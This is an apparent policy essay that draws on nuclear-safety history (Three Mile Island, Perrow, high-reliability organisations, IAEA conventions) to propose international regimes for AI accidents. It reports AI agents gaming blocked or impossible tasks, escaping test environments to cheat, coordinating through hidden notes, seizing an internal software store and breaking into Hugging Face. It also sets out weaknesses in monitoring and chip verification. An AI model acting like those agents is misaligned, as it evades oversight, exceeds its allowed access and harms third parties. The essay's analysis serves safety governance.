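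An off switch looks dependable at present if the developer knows where every copy of the AI is and notices the problem in time, but in July a developer did not notice a problem in time.

### Whether small incidents can teach what Three Mile Island taught

The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor without physically hurting anyone, and it led the industry to change its training, control rooms and way of sharing information. A presidential commission with the power to compel testimony published its findings within about six months.

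The commission also found that the industry had failed to learn from an earlier, less serious incident. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake could uncover the core of a reactor running at higher power, but his warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

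AI developers now have plenty of small incidents to learn from. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that agents at Anthropic had also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

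The cases have enough in common to offer a practical lesson, as the stuck valve did. Agents given a blocked or impossible task often look for a way around it, and training can strengthen this habit. OpenAI found that in some training runs its system had rewarded agents for getting into places they were not supposed to reach, and that such attempts had then become more frequent. Any developer can remove impossible tasks, check what it rewards and watch agents that have been stuck for a long time.

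We can probably learn less from these incidents than from Three Mile Island. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and Forlini notes that the company rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The lessons may also become outdated sooner, because the next AI model may fail in a new way, while a lesson about a valve applies for as long as plants use that valve.

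An uncorrected AI incident can also make the next one more likely, whereas a stuck valve at a reactor in Ohio did not make valves in Pennsylvania more likely to stick. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in a software store they all used. The research model was being trained during that period, and in July its agents quickly recreated the same kind of message board.

The July investigation was also much narrower than the one in 1979. METR and Redwood had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, after OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data. They had agreed to answer seven questions about a fixed period. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR stood by its conclusions, but disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had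 influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that companies should give investigators the access that the US transport accident board gets, or that legislators should force them to. The comparison is reasonable because an airline cannot tell crash investigators which days of a flight's history they may study.

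Small incidents can probably teach developers a good deal about their own monitoring, test environments and emergency response. They are weaker evidence about how a much more capable model would behave. Some experts fear that a serious loss of control would be permanent, leaving no later generation of systems to improve. Others think this very unlikely. Three Mile Island can't settle the disagreement, because its containment building held, which is roughly what engineers had designed it to do.

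### A review in 2029

Reactors change slowly enough for the Convention on Nuclear Safety's three-year review cycle. A plant under construction today may still be running in the 2080s, and a regulator who studied it in 2026 will recognise it when the parties next meet in April 2029.

Frontier AI is moving much faster, and METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled suggests it is still accelerating. METR spent 11 weeks on the estimate and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

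The next nuclear review comes about 29 months after METR's assessment. The table shows how much progress Anthropic would make in that time if each estimate were right and the pace then stayed constant. Progress is measured in months at Anthropic's old pace.

| Estimate | Multiple of the old pace | Progress by April 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 | 32 months |
| With other companies' models | 1.4 | 41 months |
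| Central | 2.0 | 58 months |
| Highest | 2.9 | 84 months |

On the central estimate, a review body that met on the nuclear timetable would have to catch up on progress that would have taken almost five years at the old pace. The figure could be higher, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. It could also overstate the change, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and real work is messier.

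The reports would also be out of date by the time they were discussed. Governments submitted their reports for the April 2026 nuclear review more than seven months beforehand. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every three and a half months, though it warns that this could partly reflect METR's choice of tasks. At that rate, task length would double twice between the deadline for a report and the meeting.

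Even the existing AI arrangements lag behind the models they cover. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version said it was plausible that the company had already exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, when the 15 July models it assessed were nearly four months old. It agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

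The parties to the convention can meet outside their regular schedule, as they did after Fukushima, but that meeting took place 17 months after the accident. AI developers could be reviewed several times a year, with slow-moving subjects, such as the powers of the national regulator, left for a longer cycle. Frequent reviews would leave less time to prepare for each one, and few people are capable of doing them.

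### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies would have serious accidents however well people ran them. He studied Three Mile Island for the presidential commission and set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called these accidents "normal" because they were built into the system, though they could still be rare.

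Perrow argued that small failures will eventually combine into a large one in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't intervene before a fault spreads.

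At Three Mile Island, a control room light went out when the system sent the signal to close a valve, but the valve stayed open. Other readings seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling, which made some sense given what they could see.

Adding safety equipment does not necessarily make a system safer, because it adds parts that can interact. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

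Perrow also argued that complex systems need operators who are free to improvise when something strange happens, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control because there is no time to improvise. He did not think an organisation could do both well, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the first half of this theory well. OpenAI had given agents an internal software store so that they would not need to contact the public internet. The agents used the store both to meet each other and to get out, much as the safety plate at Fermi became the blockage. The break-in also required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long running times and the presence of other agents. OpenAI describes the causes as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

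Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic than Perrow. From the 1980s they studied organisations, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous, complex systems with very few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations", as they called them, put safety ahead of output, train constantly and keep backups for people as well as equipment. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank, which is a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma.

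They also reward people for reporting mistakes. In one story from this research, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere and searched the deck. The next day, the sailor's commander publicly praised him.

OpenAI's own timeline suggests that a more alert organisation could have prevented the break-in.

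| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training start finding and answering each other's notes |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices the messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the software store, and take it offline |
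| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with new protections |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for security incidents had not understood what the agents' messages to each other meant. On an aircraft carrier run as the Berkeley researchers describe, the 27 June alert would probably have stopped the test.

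Perrow's supporters could reply that warnings look obvious only afterwards. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the optimists' theory to hold up better, since few organisations had stronger reasons to be careful. Instead he found a long series of near misses, some caused partly by backup systems, and officials who were often slow to learn from them.

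The high-reliability view seems more useful for the July incident. OpenAI's system was complex but not very tightly coupled, because staff could have paused the test for a month without endangering anyone. AI agents that help run power grids or hospitals may be more tightly coupled, because stopping them could itself do harm. Under Perrow's theory, it would be better to avoid that situation by keeping agents apart, limiting what they can reach and leaving time for people to intervene.

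The high-reliability approach requires an organisation to accept delay whenever something looks odd, and it works best with a technology that staff know thoroughly. These conditions are hard for an AI developer to meet, because it works with a new model every few months and its rivals may not accept the same delay.

### Civil and military uses

Diplomats could leave military reactors out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety and still cover most of the world's power plants. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use. A civil power plant can run without weapon-grade uranium and without anyone separating plutonium from its used fuel. In AI, no capability or setting divides peaceful systems from harmful ones.

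A treaty on AI accidents might not need such a line. It could cover a model's developer regardless of who its customers are, and exempt only what armed forces do with the model afterwards. For instance, a company's duty to monitor agents during testing does not depend on who will buy them.

A government could declare its most capable models to be defence projects and so exempt them from the treaty. The July test shows how easily it could find a reason. To design safeguards, OpenAI was measuring the models' ability to break into computers, and an intelligence agency would be interested in the same ability. The military reactors that the nuclear convention left out were separate machines on separate sites, whereas an equivalent exemption for AI could leave out the models most worth monitoring.

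Military secrecy also goes with haste. In 1957 Britain wanted material for a hydrogen bomb before an expected ban on testing. To increase production, managers at Windscale ran the reactors in ways their designers had not planned, and in October one caught fire. The fire was an accident, but the government had wanted the bomb badly enough to run the risk.

### How competition makes an unwanted risk acceptable

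There is good evidence that AI developers want to avoid losing control. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face, and it responded by halting work on its research model and restricting access to every copy. An accident at one company could also bring stricter rules for the others, as Three Mile Island did for American power companies. An AI developer should be easier to work with than a state secretly building a bomb.

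But wanting to avoid an accident is not the same as being willing to pay for it. Suppose that five companies are each about to release a model, and that each release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Suppose that one company could halve its own risk by spending six more months on safety. If it does so alone, the total risk falls only to about 4.4%, and it loses customers to the other four. If all five wait, the risk falls to about 2.5% and none of them loses customers to the others. Each company might prefer that outcome and still not wait, because it controls only its own release. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a company bears all the losses from its own caution while everyone shares the benefit.

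Better safety methods do not automatically solve this. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which spending on safety can increase total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the example above, a technique that halved the danger of each release would leave the total risk about the same if companies responded by releasing twice as often.

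American power companies faced less competitive pressure in 1979, because a utility with a local monopoly could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival. An AI company that paused to fix a system could lose both customers and staff, and some AI company leaders believe that whoever builds the most capable systems first will have a lasting advantage.

Those leaders know about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Two months later METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up.

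The five-company example predicts this behavior, though critics may also see hypocrisy in it. A company that thinks the race is dangerous, and that its rivals would be less careful, has a reason to call for a general slowdown and to keep pace until one happens. This argument is convenient for the company, and its rivals can make it just as sincerely, so they all knowingly take a risk that none of them wants.

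Governments face a similar choice. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers who favour international agreements expect competition between states to make them neglect safety. To stay ahead of a military rival, a government might accept a 1% risk of losing control of AI that it would never accept for economic growth. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Each may think a short delay would cost it the lead.

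A country that believes its rival has slowed AI development can slow down too without fear of falling behind. But peer review and voluntary reports may not convince it, because a rival that secretly carried on would gain so much. Even if two governments fully agreed about the danger of an accident, they could still need something like safeguards inspections before either would slow down.

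## Proposals to use nuclear safety tools for AI

Writers who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI have mostly studied weapons. Hatz sorts 43 such works into four groups. Three deal mainly with the invention of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, and international bodies and treaties. The fourth covers safety regulation within countries and cites only seven works, all from 2024 or 2025. Two works cited elsewhere in the review also draw on nuclear safety, bringing the total to nine of the 43, or about a fifth. This count is rough because Hatz gives no totals and some works cover both weapons and safety.

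The seven works on domestic safety mostly propose rules for companies. One idea, "affirmative safety", would require a developer to show that its risks are below a set limit before going ahead, as a reactor operator must. Another would have developers decide in advance which kinds of events they will report. If OpenAI had published such a list, the Australian health institute could have known whether to expect a warning.

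Another idea comes from nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator liable for an accident, caps the amount, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. The same rules would give AI developers a financial reason to be careful without requiring inspectors. But the public would bear any losses above the cap, and no payment would help much after a permanent loss of control.

### Standards, reporting and emergency help

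Cha's 2024 article *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* takes the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations as its model. Hatz groups Cha with writers who think an international AI agency could set standards, promote safe use and help countries cooperate. Cha also raises the familiar objections that software is hard to monitor and that private companies dominate AI development. The monitoring objection is weaker against safety standards than against safeguards, because a regulator can apply a standard without tracking every model. Hatz does not report whom Cha's framework would bind, what would trigger action or what would follow a breach.

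The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws more directly on the safety conventions than any other proposal. The conference is a Beijing-based international organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese event. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The paper proposes that the UN General Assembly set up an AI safety platform that would borrow, among other things, the Convention on Nuclear Safety's peer review. Later treaties could gradually create duties for member states.

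An appendix to the proposal cites the Early Notification Convention as a precedent for cross-border reports about dangerous models. It also suggests learning from the IAEA's event scale, which runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. A similar scale for AI would have helped Australian ministers judge the Medicare breach quickly, although governments would first have to agree what each level means.

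The World Internet Conference wants countries to be able, in an emergency, to suspend risky experiments, halt the use of a model and freeze funds. These powers are stronger than any in the nuclear safety conventions. But a government that broke the rules would mainly suffer damage to its international reputation, which seems unlikely to make the United States or China stop a company it considered vital to its security.

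The proposal also treats nuclear safety and nuclear safeguards as one regime. Its account of "nuclear safety" combines the IAEA's "rigorous inspections", which come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the notification, assistance and peer review that the safety conventions provide. A government reading this account might refuse to join a peer review because it expected inspectors to follow.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, suggests something narrower, an AI version of the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which spreads information in a nuclear crisis and helps countries ask for assistance. The AI centre could make sure that governments' crisis lines work and that developers have emergency plans. An emergency would trigger its work, and Wasil proposes no penalty. A country would therefore give up very little by joining, which makes this one of the easiest proposals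 to adopt.

Such a centre would need to know which incidents justify an urgent response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight tests for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, only an alert, or neither. A developer's loss of control over a model would call for an immediate response, even if nobody had been hurt. So would the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

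The framework also treats small incidents with the same root cause as one larger incident. OpenAI's published cases might qualify, since many involved agents that looked for a way around a blocked task. But when Gomez and colleagues applied their tests to ten incidents, they chose one involving an autonomous agent to represent loss of control, and it received only an alert. That may have been right for a single small case, but it also suggests that people applying the tests could disagree about when a developer has lost control.

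### Limits on training

Other proposals would stop a developer from training or using a model until someone had judged it safe enough. They usually begin with the amount of computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering all models above a computing threshold, including military ones. Government AI institutes would test each model periodically during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the country would have to ensure that work on the model paused. An international body could inspect data centres to reduce suspicion between governments. To be effective, the treaty would need both the United States and China. The proposal does not set a penalty for a government that lets its developers continue work that should have paused.

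The treaty would also require audits of safety culture, an idea that comes from the nuclear industry. The IAEA uses the term for the attitudes and behaviour that make safety an overriding priority in an organisation. On its visits, it reads procedures and interviews staff to learn how well they understand the risks and whether they discuss them. An auditor at OpenAI could have asked on-call staff what they would do if a monitoring tool raised an alert during a test. When this happened in June 2026, their response was that the test could continue.

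*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions: national regulation, an international AI agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project by the United States and its allies to train the most advanced models. Companies planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would notify their government and eventually need its approval. The proposal would enforce compliance by restricting access to advanced chips. A company that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of them, and a country without a certified system of regulation could not import them.

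This would be a serious penalty because so few companies make the chips. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on an international list of sensitive nuclear goods. But the penalty would not restrain the United States, which would control the supply together with its allies, and it would have less effect on China as Chinese chips improved. The joint project could make matters worse, since Chinese officials would be submitting their companies' plans to an agency while their main rivals worked together on a competing model.

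In 1976, the IAEA gave up its small power to carry out routine safety inspections, though Belfield also describes it as monitoring the safety of power plants to ensure that firms and states comply. An AI agency that enforced safety standards through inspections would go well beyond the nuclear precedent.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules that depend on the level of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until sufficient safety measures existed.

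| Proposal | Nuclear tool | Whom it would bind | Trigger | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | Peer review, notification, event scale | UN members, through later treaties | A serious risk or emergency | Damage to reputation |
| Wasil (emergency centre) | Emergency communication | Participating countries | An emergency | No penalty proposed |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety-culture audits, safety cases, inspections | Countries and their developers | Computing above a threshold | No set penalty for a country |
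| Belfield | Safety cases, safeguards, non-proliferation | Countries and their developers | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Loss of access to chips |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Resembles reactor licensing | Countries that join | Level of risk | A body to settle disputes |

Several proposals from 2026 emphasize limits more than accident prevention. Larsen, Dean and colleagues' *AI 2040* (2026) sets out a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, and has separate plans for transparency and verification. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would combine checks built into chips with oversight like the IAEA's.

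In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cited the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. After world leaders discussed the AI race at the UN that month, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

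Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). That difficulty is a good reason to doubt a limit that relies on controlling who has the technology. It is less of an obstacle to peer review, which works with whichever developers a government can already regulate.

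### When peer review is enough

A combined regime would use peer review where countries share an interest in avoiding accidents, and verification where a limit costs them an advantage. What matters is how much a government could gain by cheating. It has reason to keep to a rule if:

G < p × L

A country's incentive to break a rule in secret depends on what it would gain, how likely it is to get caught and what it would then lose. If two countries exchange advice on how to keep AI agents apart during tests, neither gains much by ignoring good advice, so the arrangement can work without inspectors or penalties.

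Suppose a government could gain a six-month lead over its rival by breaking a limit on AI training. If it values that lead at 100 units and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed 200 units to deter it. If inspectors raised the chance of detection to 90%, a penalty of just over 111 units would be enough. Better verification therefore makes an agreement possible with milder penalties, which is useful when the parties are too powerful to punish severely.

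Incident reporting falls between these cases. Everyone benefits from learning about accidents, but a company or country may gain by hiding its own, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl. Even though countries agree on the aim, they would probably need to supplement voluntary reports with some independent monitoring.

### An agreement to wait for a safety case

Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP until its regulator has accepted a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, in which the developer identifies the hazards and shows that it has kept the risks below a set level.

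The two countries would need several nuclear tools for this one agreement.

| Step | Tool | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Set and revise the limit | Common technical standards | Experts from both countries |
| Declare chips and planned training | Safeguards declaration | Developers, through their governments |
| Write the safety case | Safety assessment by the operator | Developer |
| Accept or reject it | Licensing | National regulator |
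| Question the regulator's decision | Peer review | Regulators and AI institutes abroad |
| Check that nobody exceeds the limit while waiting | Verification | International inspectors |
| Watch the approved training | On-site review | Outside assessors |
| Respond if something goes wrong | Notification and assistance | Both governments and an emergency centre |

Even choosing the limit would be difficult. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. The highest was still below the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a model from 2023. An agreement with a limit that low would cover many existing models, and regulators could spend most of their time on harmless ones. A much higher limit would be easier to manage, but the experts would need to revise it often, perhaps every few months, as algorithms improved.

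The safety case would also have to cover a model that does not exist yet. A reactor's designers can calculate how its cooling system will behave, but an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. The first safety case would therefore have to focus on the training: which computers the model could reach, how staff would notice a problem and who could stop the run. The developer could then seek approval in stages, with new tests before each. For a run like those that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, the regulator might have asked for proof that agents could not leave each other messages.

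For now, much of the evidence would be test results, which cannot certify a model as safe. A regulator would have to use its judgement, and a company whose case it rejected could reasonably complain that nobody had agreed what was good enough.

The decision to accept a safety case is probably the weakest step. A government that wants its own company to stay ahead could accept a poor case, and counting chips would not reveal this. Under the nuclear model, foreign reviewers could only advise. A stronger version would let them read the case and question the regulator before training began. A disputes body like the one Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would handle disagreements the two sides could not resolve. Developers would worry about trade secrets, but an argument about containment and shutdown need not reveal much about how a company trains its models.

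### How inspectors could check the wait

Verification would begin with the chips. The time needed to reach the limit is:

T = C / (N × r)

C is the limit, N is the number of chips and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. If a company used all of its 500,000 registered chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 23 days.

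Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with undeclared training. If a company has diverted a fraction *f* of its chips and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Chips diverted | Time to reach the limit | Random checks for a 99% chance of finding one |
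|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (all) | 23 days | 1 |
| 50,000 (10%) | 8 months | 44 |
| 5,000 (1%) | 6 years | 459 |

A large diversion would be easy to find, and a small one would take years to matter.

The calculation assumes that an auditor can recognise a diverted chip. But Belfield's method shows only whether a chip is in use, not what it is calculating. A company with millions of customers has a legitimate reason to keep its chips busy, so it could pass off secret training as ordinary service. Auditors would also need reliable records of each chip's work. Researchers have proposed building location tracking and other checks into chips, but Scholefield and colleagues rank these as the least feasible of four kinds of verification, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial data. Unregistered chips would also remain a problem.

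If the evidence looked suspicious, one side could ask for an inspection. The OPCW can launch such a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of notification, according to Wasil. Secret training would take at least 23 days in this example, so an inspection that quick could catch it in progress.

If a breach were found, the parties would still have to decide how to respond. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. The United States or China could also use its veto to block action. The most credible penalty would be for the other country to stop observing the limit too. That could be a strong deterrent, but one false alarm could then destroy the agreement. The parties should therefore agree on intermediate steps, such as a written question, a challenge inspection and a temporary halt to chip deliveries.

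Proposals should also treat different failures differently. A developer with a weak safety case should have to improve it and wait. One that promptly reports an accident during approved training should get help. Only deliberate training above the limit without approval should be penalized as a breach. If the same penalties applied to all three, developers would have a reason to hide accidents.

### Inspections and candour

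The main objection to combining the two regimes is that people may say less to a safety reviewer if they expect an inspector to hear about it. Suppose an engineer admits that monitoring failed for two weeks, and that nobody knows what AI agents did with 20,000 chips during that time. A safety reviewer would want to know why the monitoring failed, but an inspector might suspect a secret training run, so the company's lawyers would probably advise the engineer to say as little as possible.

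Other fields have tried to reduce this fear. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without blame, as Gomez and colleagues note. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that, similarly, reporting a serious incident under the EU's code of practice is not an admission of wrongdoing. Confidentiality serves a similar purpose in nuclear peer review. The concern that inspections would silence people is reasonable, though these examples do not prove it.

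Supporters of a combined regime can reply that the IAEA already handles both safeguards and safety, with inspectors and safety experts in separate departments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the legal division between the two, in which verification is under international authority and reactor safety is under national authority. A plant manager can tell a visiting safety team about a poorly maintained pump without giving safeguards inspectors any evidence about missing plutonium.

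Safety and safeguards inspections are harder to keep apart in AI. An inspector can learn almost nothing about a nuclear plant's plutonium accounts from the condition of a pump, but could find both a safety failure and a breach of the training limit in the same computer logs. The IAEA's 1956 Statute planned a single staff of inspectors for both jobs, but the agency separated the jobs before it had appointed any safety inspectors. Its experience therefore cannot show how open operators would have been with a single staff.

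A workable separation would have to control what information passes between the two groups. Inspectors mostly need numbers. In the engineer's example, 20,000 chips running for two weeks could have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2.4% of the limit. The inspectors could record that figure and check that the computation was not part of a larger run, without needing the engineer's name or the details of the monitoring failure.

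Inspectors could share information with safety reviewers more freely than the reverse. If chip accounts revealed that an AI system was using computers without permission, as the plutonium accounts revealed the leak at Thorp, the inspectors should tell the safety reviewers at once.

Safety reviewers would still need one exception to confidentiality. If they found clear evidence of an unapproved training run above the limit, they could not reasonably keep it secret from the other country. The exception would make some employees more cautious. But a narrow written exception is easier to work with than a vague one, and an engineer reporting an ordinary failure would know that it did not apply.

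The two governments could also put the safety reviews and the training limit in separate agreements. If they had a dispute over inspections, as Iran and the IAEA did, their regulators could still warn each other about accidents.
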